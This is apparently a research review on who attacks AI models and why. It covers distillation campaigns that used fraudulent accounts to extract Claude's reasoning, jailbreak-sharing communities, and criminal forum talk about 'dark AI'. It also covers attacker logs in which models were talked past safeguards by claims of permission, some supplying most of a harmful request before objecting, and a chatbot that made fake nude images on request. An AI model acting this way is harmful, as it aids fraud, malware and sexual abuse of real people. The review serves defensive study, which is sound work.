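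1. *Getting access.* The copier opens accounts under false names or goes through the resale networks that also handle stolen keys. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so developers there have to disguise where they are.
2. *Asking.* Software sends a large number of questions about a skill the copier wants, such as programming. Each one may look ordinary. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company says it recognises a campaign when variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.
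3. *Collecting the reasoning.* The teacher's step-by-step working is often more useful than the answer alone, because the student can learn the steps. Providers usually hide or summarise this working, so copiers look for ways to make the model write it out. One company tested over 12,000 requests with different techniques. Most failed, and it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.
4. *Cleaning.* The copier removes bad answers and puts the rest into a standard format. Some companies had Claude do this too.
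5. *Training.* The student learns to reproduce the chosen answers, or it practises on tasks while the teacher grades its attempts.

A small project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University publicly followed much of the same process. In 2024 its researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train a version of Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters found the project while reviewing Chinese documents and reported it in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can use it many times.

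### The scale of the copying

Anthropic has published two sets of figures on exchanges (a request and its reply) that it attributes to Chinese developers:

| Company | Announced February 2026 | Announced September 2026 | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not listed | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | Not given |
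| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not listed | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not listed | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The February figures add up to more than 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. This roughly twelvefold difference isn't a reliable measure of growth in copying, because the February announcement gives no dates for the campaigns, the two lists cover different companies, and Anthropic strengthened its detection during 2026. Neither announcement gives Claude's total traffic, so outsiders can't work out what share of its use these exchanges represent.

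It is also hard to tell which company an exchange came from. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three used the same intermediaries. Bans didn't necessarily reduce the volume. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

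Some of the exchanges began with customers who had no part in the copying. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. This is nearly the reverse of the trick suggested by the Ollure decoys, where hidden instructions told weak models to pose as strong ones. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of forwarding requests, including some that contained working passwords for a Russian government database. These customers had apparently not agreed to send their data to an American company.

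Google's main example is a much smaller, single attack of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected it as it happened. Lawfare mentions this figure alongside Anthropic's 16 million, but Anthropic's figure combines the campaigns of three companies, so the difference doesn't show that copiers preferred Claude.

Distillation is the attack most obviously linked to capability, since a copier has little to learn from a model weaker than its own. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February concentrated on programming, reasoning and tool use, which the company considers Claude's main strengths. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Safeguards also affected the choice of model. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's strongest publicly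 available model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and a rival company's best model because they thought those had weaker protection.

Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos. The other attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are less capable. This isn't good evidence that attackers prefer weaker models, because the strongest ones had tighter safeguards or, like Mythos, weren't available to the general public.

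### The American advisory and the Chinese reply

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models on an industrial scale. The companies obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling this copying "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

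They were more careful about the Chinese state, writing only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this does not mean the government directed the campaigns.

China rejected the accusations the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called them unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to the state-run *Global Times* (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials had made a similar defence in private talks in July. They also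 said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters, but made no concrete commitments.

The two governments are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic and Google agree that distillation is a legitimate method, but object to companies using it on their models without permission. The Chinese ministries defended the method but did not answer the allegations about fake accounts and disguised locations.

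*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers build products on Chinese models, but this is relatively weak support for the charge of double standards because those models are open, meaning their makers release them for others to use. Critics have a stronger case in Anthropic's own record. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) found that many commentators had little sympathy for the company.

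People with knowledge of the industry also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Even Michael Kratsios, the White House official who accused foreign companies of industrial-scale copying in April, argued that the copied abilities might not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International reports that he warned in his memo of products that seem to match American models on selected tests, which is a weaker claim than saying they are equally good.

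A developer could measure how much copied answers improved one of its own models by training it twice, with and without them. Anthropic reports that distillation greatly improved the student model in its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. This makes a large effect plausible, but the experiments didn't measure how much Alibaba or Moonshot gained.

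### Outside confirmation and the companies' interests

The claim that Chinese developers train models on answers from American models has strong outside confirmation, much of it from the Chinese developers themselves. The AsiaOne article draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Some of the papers, including one from Alibaba, name the OpenAI models that produced the training material.

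There is less outside evidence of large-scale deception. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral source. The US advisory describes fraudulent accounts and intermediaries much as Anthropic does, but the agencies may have relied partly on information from the AI companies. They didn't just repeat Anthropic's list, since they named StepFun, which Anthropic has not accused in its reports, and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic accused later that month. The totals for each company come only from Anthropic's records.

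All three providers benefit from threat reports that show them catching attackers, and in the distillation dispute they are also accusing competitors. Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which would slow some of the companies it was accusing. It also presents copying as a danger to national security, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Google takes a narrower view and says that distillation attacks don't usually put ordinary users at risk. These interests affect which cases the companies publicise and how they describe them, though they don't make the figures false.

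The countermeasures could still harm ordinary users. The US agencies suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer mistaken for a copier would get worse answers and have no way of finding out. The provider would also count that customer as an attacker in its figures.

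## Chat logs, jailbreak communities and criminal forums

Most people who try to get around a chatbot's rules never appear in an AI company's threat report, but many leave traces elsewhere. Hobbyists post their prompts, public research collections hold millions of ordinary conversations, and criminals discuss AI on forums that researchers can copy. These sources cover far more people than the threat reports do, but much of the evidence about criminals comes from what they say, which may differ from what they do.

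### Hobbyists who share jailbreaks

Early ChatGPT jailbreaks were often long texts that told the model to play a character with no rules. The user added the forbidden question at the end. One text could work with many questions, so people could copy it from strangers without understanding it.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mainly by the labels users had given them. Of these jailbreaks, 425 came from three Reddit forums, 469 from six Discord servers, 509 from three prompt-sharing websites and two from two public datasets.

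Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord accounted for at least 62 per cent of each month's new jailbreaks. From September, websites such as FlowGPT, where users publish prompts of all kinds, accounted for more than 75 per cent. New types of jailbreak had usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts where AI companies might notice them. One family of prompts took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit.

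Two of the newest large families of jailbreaks appeared only on FlowGPT. Newcomers could have written many of them, so the change may not mean that the same people moved.

Shen and colleagues also describe 131 jailbreak "communities", by which they mean groups of similar prompts, not people. A program counted how many letters would have to change to turn one jailbreak into another, then grouped the close matches. About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small groups over 42 days. For the 11 largest groups, the averages were 24 accounts and 208 days, perhaps because people keep passing on and adapting a prompt that works.

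Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 posted only one. A small core of committed hobbyists, 28 accounts in all, kept producing them for more than 100 days, and the busiest posted 36 in 250 days across three Discord servers. The collection leaves out people who copied a jailbreak without posting one, and they may well have been the largest group.

FlowGPT asked contributors which model each prompt was for. About 90 per cent of its jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and less than 3 per cent for GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model. If capability alone attracted jailbreakers, one would expect the reverse. But GPT-3.5 was free in ChatGPT and GPT-4 required a subscription, so far more people could use the weaker model. The figures also count prompts rather than uses, and one prompt could have had a single user or thousands.

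The total of 1,405 is approximate. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reused the collection in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* and found that some of its labels were wrong, so they relabelled the jailbreaks by hand. They combined these jailbreaks with prompts from an archived jailbreak website and used its visitors' votes to simulate how popular each prompt was on a given day.

A detector trained on the first month of this data missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. When Piet and colleagues retrained it every week on its own earlier classifications, it kept up with new jailbreaks without new human labels. This worked because the shared jailbreaks changed gradually. Hobbyists apparently adapted one another's texts much more often than they invented new methods.

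### Toxic language in two million conversations

People who post jailbreaks are unusual, so chat logs are a better source on ordinary users. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public collections totalling 2.2 million conversations. Nearly 2 million came from two general collections, LMSYS and WildChat. The others included conversations from ShareGPT, a website that encouraged people to post their "wildest" ChatGPT conversations, and from contests at the hacking conference DEF CON.

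Nobody could read so many conversations, so Creo and colleagues relied on automatic toxicity scores, which estimate how abusive, hateful or otherwise offensive a text is. They counted a score of 0.5 out of 1 as toxic and sorted the conversations into three groups:

| Who wrote something toxic | What the study called it | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and model | Successful jailbreak | 36,288 | 1.6% |
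| User only | Unsuccessful jailbreak | 73,941 | 3.3% |
| Neither, or the model only | Normal conversation | 2,114,400 | 95.0% |

They then took a sample of about 104,000 conversations and measured how complex the users' messages were. The measures included length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how far a compression program could shrink the text. To compare two groups, they used a statistic called Cliff's delta. If A is a random message from one group and B is a random message from the other,

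delta = (chance that A scores higher) − (chance that B scores higher)

A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and a delta of 1 means that one group always does. The largest difference between jailbreaks and normal conversations was 0.20, for length. Ignoring ties, this means that a message from a "successful jailbreak" was longer than a normal one about 60 per cent of the time. Nearly all the other differences were negligible.

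Creo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users' jailbreaks reach a limit in complexity, and that this contradicts the common picture of an arms race between attackers and defenders. In WildChat, the only collection with dates over a long enough period, the toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly constant. The models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which the researchers attribute to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

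The stable level of user toxicity could be taken as evidence that better models don't provoke more attacks per conversation. That would be a useful result, but toxicity is a poor substitute for jailbreaking, for several reasons:

- A user can be toxic without attacking anything. Someone who swears at a chatbot for getting a recipe wrong has not tried to break its rules, and neither has someone who pastes in an abusive message and asks how to answer it.
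- A toxic reply may be within the rules. If a developer allows violent fiction, a model that writes some at a user's request is working as intended. Piet and colleagues note that detectors based on a model's output often flag harmless requests for this reason.
- A jailbreak can be perfectly polite. A person who falsely claims to be a security tester and asks for help breaking into a server may never write an offensive word.

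The third problem also weakens the finding about complexity. The most elaborate jailbreaks hide their purpose, for example by dividing a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts. Many of these would be classed as normal conversations based on their toxicity scores, so the method is likely to miss the most complex attacks. The finding is better evidence about crude and offensive requests, which probably make up a large share of what ordinary users try.

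For the same reasons, the rate of attempted attacks could be lower or higher than the 5 per cent of conversations with toxic user messages. Many of the users who wrote those messages weren't attacking the model, and the figure leaves out attackers whose messages weren't toxic.

### Tests and sexual play with Lee Luda

Human readers can judge a user's intentions, which a toxicity score doesn't measure. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) studied 609 conversations with the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda that users had posted as screenshots on a Korean forum devoted to the bot. Three Korean speakers labelled what each user seemed to want.

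| Apparent purpose | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Casual talk, no test | 300 | 49% |
| Testing what the system could do | 109 | 18% |
| Seeing how it reacted to social issues | 70 | 11% |
| Dating simulation or "taming" | 59 | 10% |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 | 8% |
| Extracting private information | 20 | 3% |

"Taming" means gradually training the bot to accept the role the user wants, usually a sexual one. Some users evidently saw it as a game with results worth showing to others. Taming and harassment both support the news reports of sexual abuse of Luda, but technical curiosity was nearly as common a purpose as the two combined.

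People probably posted their strangest or funniest conversations, so ordinary chat is likely to be even more common among Luda's users than in the table. The labels are also uncertain, since the three readers agreed only moderately well, and 30 further conversations were dropped because the readers couldn't agree on them at all.

Choi and colleagues then gave the same task to GPT-4. It chose the same purpose as the human readers in only 38 per cent of conversations and tended to label casual talk as testing. A count of attacks based on GPT-4's labels would therefore have been too high. Newer models may do better, but disagreement among the human readers limits how accurate any such count can be.

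### What criminals say about AI

Criminals' conversations with chatbots rarely appear in public collections, so most outside research relies on the forums where they trade tools and advice. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses CrimeBB, a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. The archive covers more than 15 years, and most of it has nothing to do with AI.

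The researchers searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" and kept discussions that started after October 2022, which left 97,895 threads dating up to December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely, and one researcher looked through more than 20,000 others. They later extended the collection to July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read another 575.

The way Hughes and colleagues chose threads affected what they found. A language model selected 2,603 of the threads they read closely, and these were mostly long discussions of programming with AI. Another 600 were sampled at random, with half of the sample balanced across topics. These were often duller, but they included uses of AI in spam and petty fraud that the model's selection had missed. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the model mostly found what they had already known to ask for.

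In 2023 and much of 2024, forum users were fascinated by "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as unrestricted and specially trained for crime. WormGPT was the best known. Users begged for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but hardly anyone described using such a tool successfully. People who claimed to have made one of these products eventually admitted that it was little more than an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could get similar or better answers by jailbreaking ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues interpret much of the excitement as a shared pastime, like buying hacking equipment and never using it.

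Interest then shifted to jailbreaking mainstream models. This worked at first, but from late 2024 users complained that methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week or even a few days. Some turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the copy on the user's computer. But these models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave worse answers.

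Forum users who did find AI helpful mostly used ordinary products for routine programming. They asked ChatGPT for help they might once have searched for online, such as explaining an error or writing a short script, and many did so for their day jobs or hobbies. These requests don't require a jailbreak. Experienced programmers benefited most because they knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes. Beginners gained much less, partly because the ready-made attack tools already circulating on the forums were easier to use.

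In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) reached similar conclusions from a much smaller but more selective collection. They read 163 threads from January to July 2025 on 21 forums, some of which admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They describe criminal use of AI in that period as "experimental curiosity". The threads mentioned 27 AI products made for crime, but 21 of these came up only once or twice, and experienced members dismissed several as scams.

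Some members avoided AI for their own safety. They assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police, and suspected that a criminal chatbot might be a trap or steal its customers' data. One advised others to imagine they were sitting in an investigator's office each time they opened a chat. These fears probably discourage some misuse even when a jailbreak would have worked.

### Spam, bots and fraud

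Hughes and colleagues found the clearest gains in businesses that already relied on automation. Some forum users made money by filling websites with text, pushing them up Google's rankings and selling advertising. Language models let them produce far more text. Others used AI to write e-books, run social media accounts that look human, promote cryptocurrencies or keep up conversations with the victims of romance scams.

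Many of these methods earned at most a few hundred dollars a week and still needed a lot of human work, because search engines and social networks penalise obvious automation. AI also hurt some of these businesses. Google's AI summaries reduced the number of visitors to spam websites, and romance scammers complained that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead.

Some of the spammers are also trying to influence chatbots. They discuss how to get ChatGPT to mention their brand, and they already have networks of fake accounts and low-quality websites that they could use for this. They have the same aim as the companies that Microsoft caught planting praise for themselves, but they work through material that a chatbot might find by searching the web.

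Sellers on the forums also made fake nude images of real women. In 2023 one charged $1 for a picture and $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues argue that people would pay for this only if mainstream tools were fairly good at refusing, and suggest that changes in the price could be used to measure how well safeguards work. This reasoning fits what happened in late 2025, when Grok, a mainstream product, made such images on request and their number rose enormously.

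In January 2026, criminals on the forums began using Claude for programming on a large scale, at about the same time as legitimate software companies. Their work was still mostly generic, and newcomers still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Many announced finished projects that nobody would buy. Jailbreaks became more elaborate as AI companies blocked the simpler ones, and more swindlers sold access to Claude that they didn't have.

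### Underground posts and attackers' own logs

The Russian security company BI.ZONE analysed more than 7,400 underground posts about AI for *Dark AI* (2026). Over 77 per cent of the posts were about getting round the restrictions on public models, and 22 per cent were about uncensored models, which cost up to $990 a month. Only about 1 per cent discussed using AI throughout an attack.

Jailbreaks were much discussed, but BI.ZONE found that code from jailbroken models usually contained errors and failed to run, although skilled attackers could assemble something useful from the pieces. None of the popular uncensored models that it tested could produce a finished tool. These findings agree with the Cambridge study. BI.ZONE also reports that targeted attacks involving AI rose by 93 per cent in 2025 and then tripled in early 2026, but its announcement doesn't give the underlying number of attacks.

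The strongest contrary evidence comes from the attackers' own computers. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini can save users' requests. Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected these records from attackers who had accidentally left them exposed online. Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, published in August 2026, describes people using AI heavily to write malware, run criminal campaigns and search for security flaws.

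Safeguards gave little protection in these cases. Attackers rarely needed sophisticated methods, and often only had to claim they had permission. Some models objected, but one did so only after supplying most of what the attacker wanted. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Talos acknowledged that the models are in "a tough spot" because they also have to help professional security testers.

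People's results depended mainly on what they already knew. Novices could build malicious tools that partly worked, but struggled to fix or improve them. Experts used AI to find many previously unknown security flaws. One moderately skilled operator scanned a list of 9,180 systems and collected passwords, source code or other data from 54 of them.

### Why the forums and the logs disagree

These sources all agree that skill matters and that beginners get less from AI than headlines suggest. They disagree about how much attackers achieve with it and how well safeguards work. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new security flaw, while Cisco Talos describes people doing so routinely. The Cambridge researchers think safeguards make a real difference, but Talos warns companies not to rely on them.

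| Source | Date of the material | What the researchers read | Whose activity it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to July 2026 | Samples from 175,290 threads | Members of forums open to anyone |
| Dupont and colleagues | January to July 2025 | 163 threads | Members of 21 forums, some of them exclusive |
| BI.ZONE | Published June 2026 | More than 7,400 posts | People posting on underground sites |
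| Cisco Talos | Published August 2026 | Saved prompts, instructions and files | Attackers who exposed their own records |

Timing explains part of the disagreement. Most of the threads the Cambridge researchers examined in detail are from before 2026, when AI agents were less capable and fewer criminals used them. Talos studied people who were already using AI agents. The forums showed much more programming with AI in 2026, but no sign of a major change in hacking.

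The two groups also looked at different people. Beginners have good reason to ask questions on an open forum, but an expert who finds a valuable flaw would do better to keep quiet until they have sold or reported it. Some people in the Talos records seem to have been legitimate researchers looking for flaws to earn rewards, and they wouldn't need a criminal forum. Dupont and colleagues point out that some forum members are probably undercover police or security analysts.

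Forum posts may not reflect what criminals actually do with AI. People may boast about things they never did or complain about a method that failed, and those who succeed may say nothing. Chat logs record actual use, but only by people who use AI, so they can't show what share of criminals use it. Cisco Talos says that use is "exploding", which may be true, but a collection drawn entirely from AI users is weak evidence for it. Anthropic's data on banned accounts has the same limitation.

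Hughes and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the objection that successful criminals keep quiet. When a new method works, somebody usually starts selling it, along with guides and support. The forums had a busy trade in chatbot accounts but almost none in AI tools for running attacks. This is fairly good evidence that such tools had not spread to ordinary forum members, but it doesn't rule out heavy use by small private groups.

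The disagreement over safeguards may be smaller than it looks. Forum users mostly want a jailbreak that works for any question and that they can share or sell. AI companies can find and block such a text, which explains why it may last only days. The attackers in the Talos records each had one task to get done and could give the model a plausible excuse for it. There was no shared text to block, and the excuse might have been true. Safeguards can therefore disrupt the trade in jailbreaks but do little to stop a determined person in a long conversation.

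### Which models criminals choose

Forum users must choose between powerful models with stricter safeguards and weaker ones with fewer restrictions. Dupont and colleagues counted which legal AI products came up in 61 threads. ChatGPT appeared in 32 of them, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12, Grok in 11, and Llama and Gemini in 6 each. Google's and Microsoft's products came up less often than surveys of technology workers would suggest, and DeepSeek and Grok more often. Users often praised the latter two for refusing less, and considered Claude hard to jailbreak. Some argued that a model running on a home computer would never be good enough for serious work.

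The attackers in the Talos records mostly used closed models from the leading companies, as Axios reports, and some seem to have paid for them with stolen company accounts. When a model refused, though, at least one attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. Claude's popularity on the forums in 2026 also suggests that capability matters, since users had considered it one of the more restrictive models. But it was becoming popular with programmers everywhere at the time, and criminals may have started using it for that reason.

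The most direct evidence that new models attract attacks is a sharp rise in underground discussion of jailbreaks in December 2025 and January 2026. BI.ZONE attributes the rise to the release of new versions of Grok, Gemini and Claude in November and of DeepSeek and GPT in December. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but publicity could also account for the rise. Old jailbreaks may also stop working on a new version, which would lead people to look for replacements even if the model were no more capable than the last. Five releases in two months make it impossible to tell whether the strongest model drew the most interest.

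## Interviews and surveys of people who attack AI systems

Forum posts and chat logs show what people typed, but usually not why. Researchers and journalists have asked some attackers directly about their reasons. Most who answered were hobbyists, ordinary users or professionals, and they gave reasons such as fun, curiosity or wanting an answer. This evidence includes almost no criminals or state hackers.

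### Twenty-eight early jailbreakers

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users began posting screenshots of ways to get round its rules. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025), in *Summon a demon and bind it*, interviewed 28 people who were doing this in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. They recorded about 57 minutes of video per person and invited interviewees to share their screens and demonstrate an attack.

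The interviewees included Microsoft and Google employees, academics, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. At least 24 were men. An earlier version of the study, *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), thanks some of them by name, including Riley Goodside, who had shown that GPT-3 would ignore its previous instructions, and Simon Willison, who later wrote about EchoLeak. These were some of the best-known people in the field, so they don't represent everyone who tries a jailbreak.

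Inie and colleagues used a method called grounded theory. Instead of testing a hypothesis, the researcher builds an explanation from what the interviewees say:

1. The team marked more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts and gave them 265 labels, such as "motivation: curiosity" and "fragile prompts".
2. They sorted the labels into 16 categories.
3. They worked out how the categories fitted together, including what leads people to attack a model, how they do it and what happens as a result.

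Inie and colleagues stopped recruiting interviewees when new interviews added little to their categories. This method suits an activity that nobody has studied before, but it can't show how common a motive is. They therefore mostly avoid exact numbers, using "most" for more than 14 people, "many" for 7 to 13 and "some" for 4 to 6. Stray was interviewed before he joined the analysis, which gave the team inside knowledge but made it less independent of the people it was studying.

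### Inner and outer motives

The study distinguishes intrinsic motives, where people enjoy attacking models or care about it for its own sake, from extrinsic ones, where they want something else from it. Most interviewees had mainly intrinsic motives and attacked models in their own time.

Fun was the most common motive. One person said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another couldn't get a model to write a fight scene between two fictional characters, but was delighted when it wrote them discussing their feelings and hugging instead. People also made up games, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips, and one person challenged friends and family to play.

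One interviewee would get curious about whether a model would do a certain thing and spend an unplanned hour or two trying variations. Most hobbyists spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack.

Many were also worried about the technology. One feared that people would trust OpenAI to control increasingly powerful AI, so he wanted to show the public that a clever opponent could easily defeat the company's safeguards. Another wanted to warn programmers that some products were unsafe to build while prompt injection had no reliable fix. Both had a reason to publish their attacks, because an attack kept private would not warn anyone.

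The interviewees' external motives were work and reputation. Some tested models for a company, and others did research on security or language. One said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Many mentioned the credit they got for contributing something useful or entertaining. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a pop song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. A former improvisational comedian enjoyed making something, publishing it and replying to the audience.

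The study may overstate the importance of an audience, because the researchers found interviewees through their public posts. The researchers also asked directly about outside rewards, so some interviewees may have mentioned reputation only because of the question.

### Five features of the activity

There was no agreed name for what these people did. They suggested "prompt engineering", "gaming", "spellcasting" and at least 20 other terms. Inie and colleagues chose "LLM red teaming" and gave it five features:

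- *It seeks limits.* People want to find out what a model can be made to do against its developer's wishes. They most often compared the model to a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to bypass.
- *It is not malicious.* None of the interviewees expressed any interest in causing harm or breaking the law.
- *It is manual.* People write the prompts themselves instead of having a program generate them. This takes little technical skill. Inie and colleagues cite a study of 92 people by Yu and colleagues, in which users without special training also managed to jailbreak models.
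- *It is a team effort.* People borrow and adapt one another's prompts, and they were careful to give credit.
- *It needs an "alchemist mindset".* People mix ingredients without knowing why they work and see what happens. One interviewee called prompts spells and models demons, which explains the paper's title.

Inie and colleagues found no malice among their interviewees partly because of how they defined the group. They studied people who share jailbreaks openly, and they treat red teaming as non-malicious by nature, so someone who used the same prompt to commit fraud would fall outside their definition. In the 2023 version of the paper, they reported that the interviewees had shown no apparent interest in crime during long and frank private conversations. In the 2025 version, they add the words "according to themselves" and concede that people would be unlikely to admit to anything illegal.

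People who share an attack method with good intentions also can't control how others use it. One interviewee was shown a website that generated illustrated children's stories, and he explained how an attacker could take it over. He didn't attack it himself, but the people he told did, and the site began producing pictures of beheadings.

### A survey of ordinary users

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, studied a much broader group. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults who closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 used a chatbot at least once a week, and 1,043 of them completed the main questionnaire. The researchers removed people who answered too fast, failed an attention check or turned out not to use chatbots, which left 906.

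The survey described jailbreaking without using the word, because many people try to get round a refusal without calling it that. Its questions were whether a chatbot had ever refused a task and, if so, whether the person had then tried to make it produce what it had refused. The paper reports answers to the second question from 338 of the 351 people who had met a refusal. Of those 338, 231 had tried to get round it, about half of them more than once.

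Grosse and Ebert put this group at a quarter, 27 per cent, 28 per cent and nearly a third of users in different parts of their paper, partly because they use different denominators. The 231 people are 28 per cent of the 834 who answered the question about refusals and 25 per cent of all 906 regular users. If the sample is representative, about 9 per cent of UK adults, or millions of people, were regular users who had tried this by mid-2024. By comparison, the largest collection of shared jailbreaks from 2023 came from only 803 accounts.

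Among respondents whom a chatbot had refused, 68 per cent had tried to get round the refusal, a much higher share than among all respondents. Most of those who hadn't tried had never been refused. A chatbot that refuses more requests will therefore probably face more attempts to get round its rules, even if it is no more capable than its rivals.

The survey offered three reasons for trying, and people could choose more than one. Slightly over half of the 231 people who had tried chose each reason; the paper reports this as 13 or 14 per cent of all 906 users. The table compares these reasons with the motives from the interviews.

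| Motive | Inie and colleagues, 28 interviewees | Grosse and Ebert, 231 people who had tried |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring what the system can do | Common, but no count | 129 (56%) |
| Fun or entertainment | More than 14 | 121 (52%) |
| Wanting the refused information | Not listed as a motive | 120 (52%) |
| Concern about the technology | 7 to 13 | Not offered as an answer |
| Reputation or an audience | 7 to 13 | Not offered as an answer |
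| Working as a tester for a company | 4 to 6 | Not offered as an answer |

The paper reports that 191 people gave only one reason, but its other figures imply 126. Another 65 gave two reasons and 38 gave all three, so nearly half gave more than one.

Grosse and Ebert added the most popular answer, exploring limits, after volunteers who tested the first draft of the questionnaire suggested it. Other motives might also have been popular if the survey had listed them. People could write in their own reason, but only two did. One was writing a book and mentioned a gory scene, and the other felt that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong".

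About 32 per cent of the men and 16 per cent of the women had tried to get round a refusal. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots were more likely to have tried, as were the newest users and those who had used chatbots longest. There was no clear difference by age. However, when the researchers combined these traits in one statistical model, none reliably predicted who would try.

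### Users who make indirect attacks easier

The same survey shows how many people use chatbots in ways that could expose them to indirect prompt injection. Of the 601 people who used a chatbot at work, 236 (39 per cent) had given it material that someone else had created, 142 (24 per cent) had connected it to another program, such as their email or calendar, and 72 (12 per cent) had done both. Of the 763 who used a chatbot in their free time, 63 (8 per cent) had done both.

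These figures show that by mid-2024, before AI agents became common, a noticeable minority of ordinary users had already created the basic conditions for such an attack. They don't show that anyone was attacked. Most documents contain no planted instructions, and the survey didn't establish whether people had uploaded the documents to the same chatbot they had connected to other programs. At work, the only predictor of whether people connected other programs was whether they were allowed to use chatbots there. Employers' policies may therefore affect how many targets attackers can reach, separately from any improvement in the models.

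### Refusals, resentment and verbal abuse

Some of the 120 people who wanted information were probably annoyed when they didn't get it, but the survey had no question about anger. Grosse and Ebert suggest that frustration with a poorly designed product could explain part of the behaviour, and they leave the question to later research. The person who had done "nothing wrong" clearly thought the refusal was a mistake. A refusal can also come from a fault instead of a rule, and 47 people said they had noticed it because of an error message.

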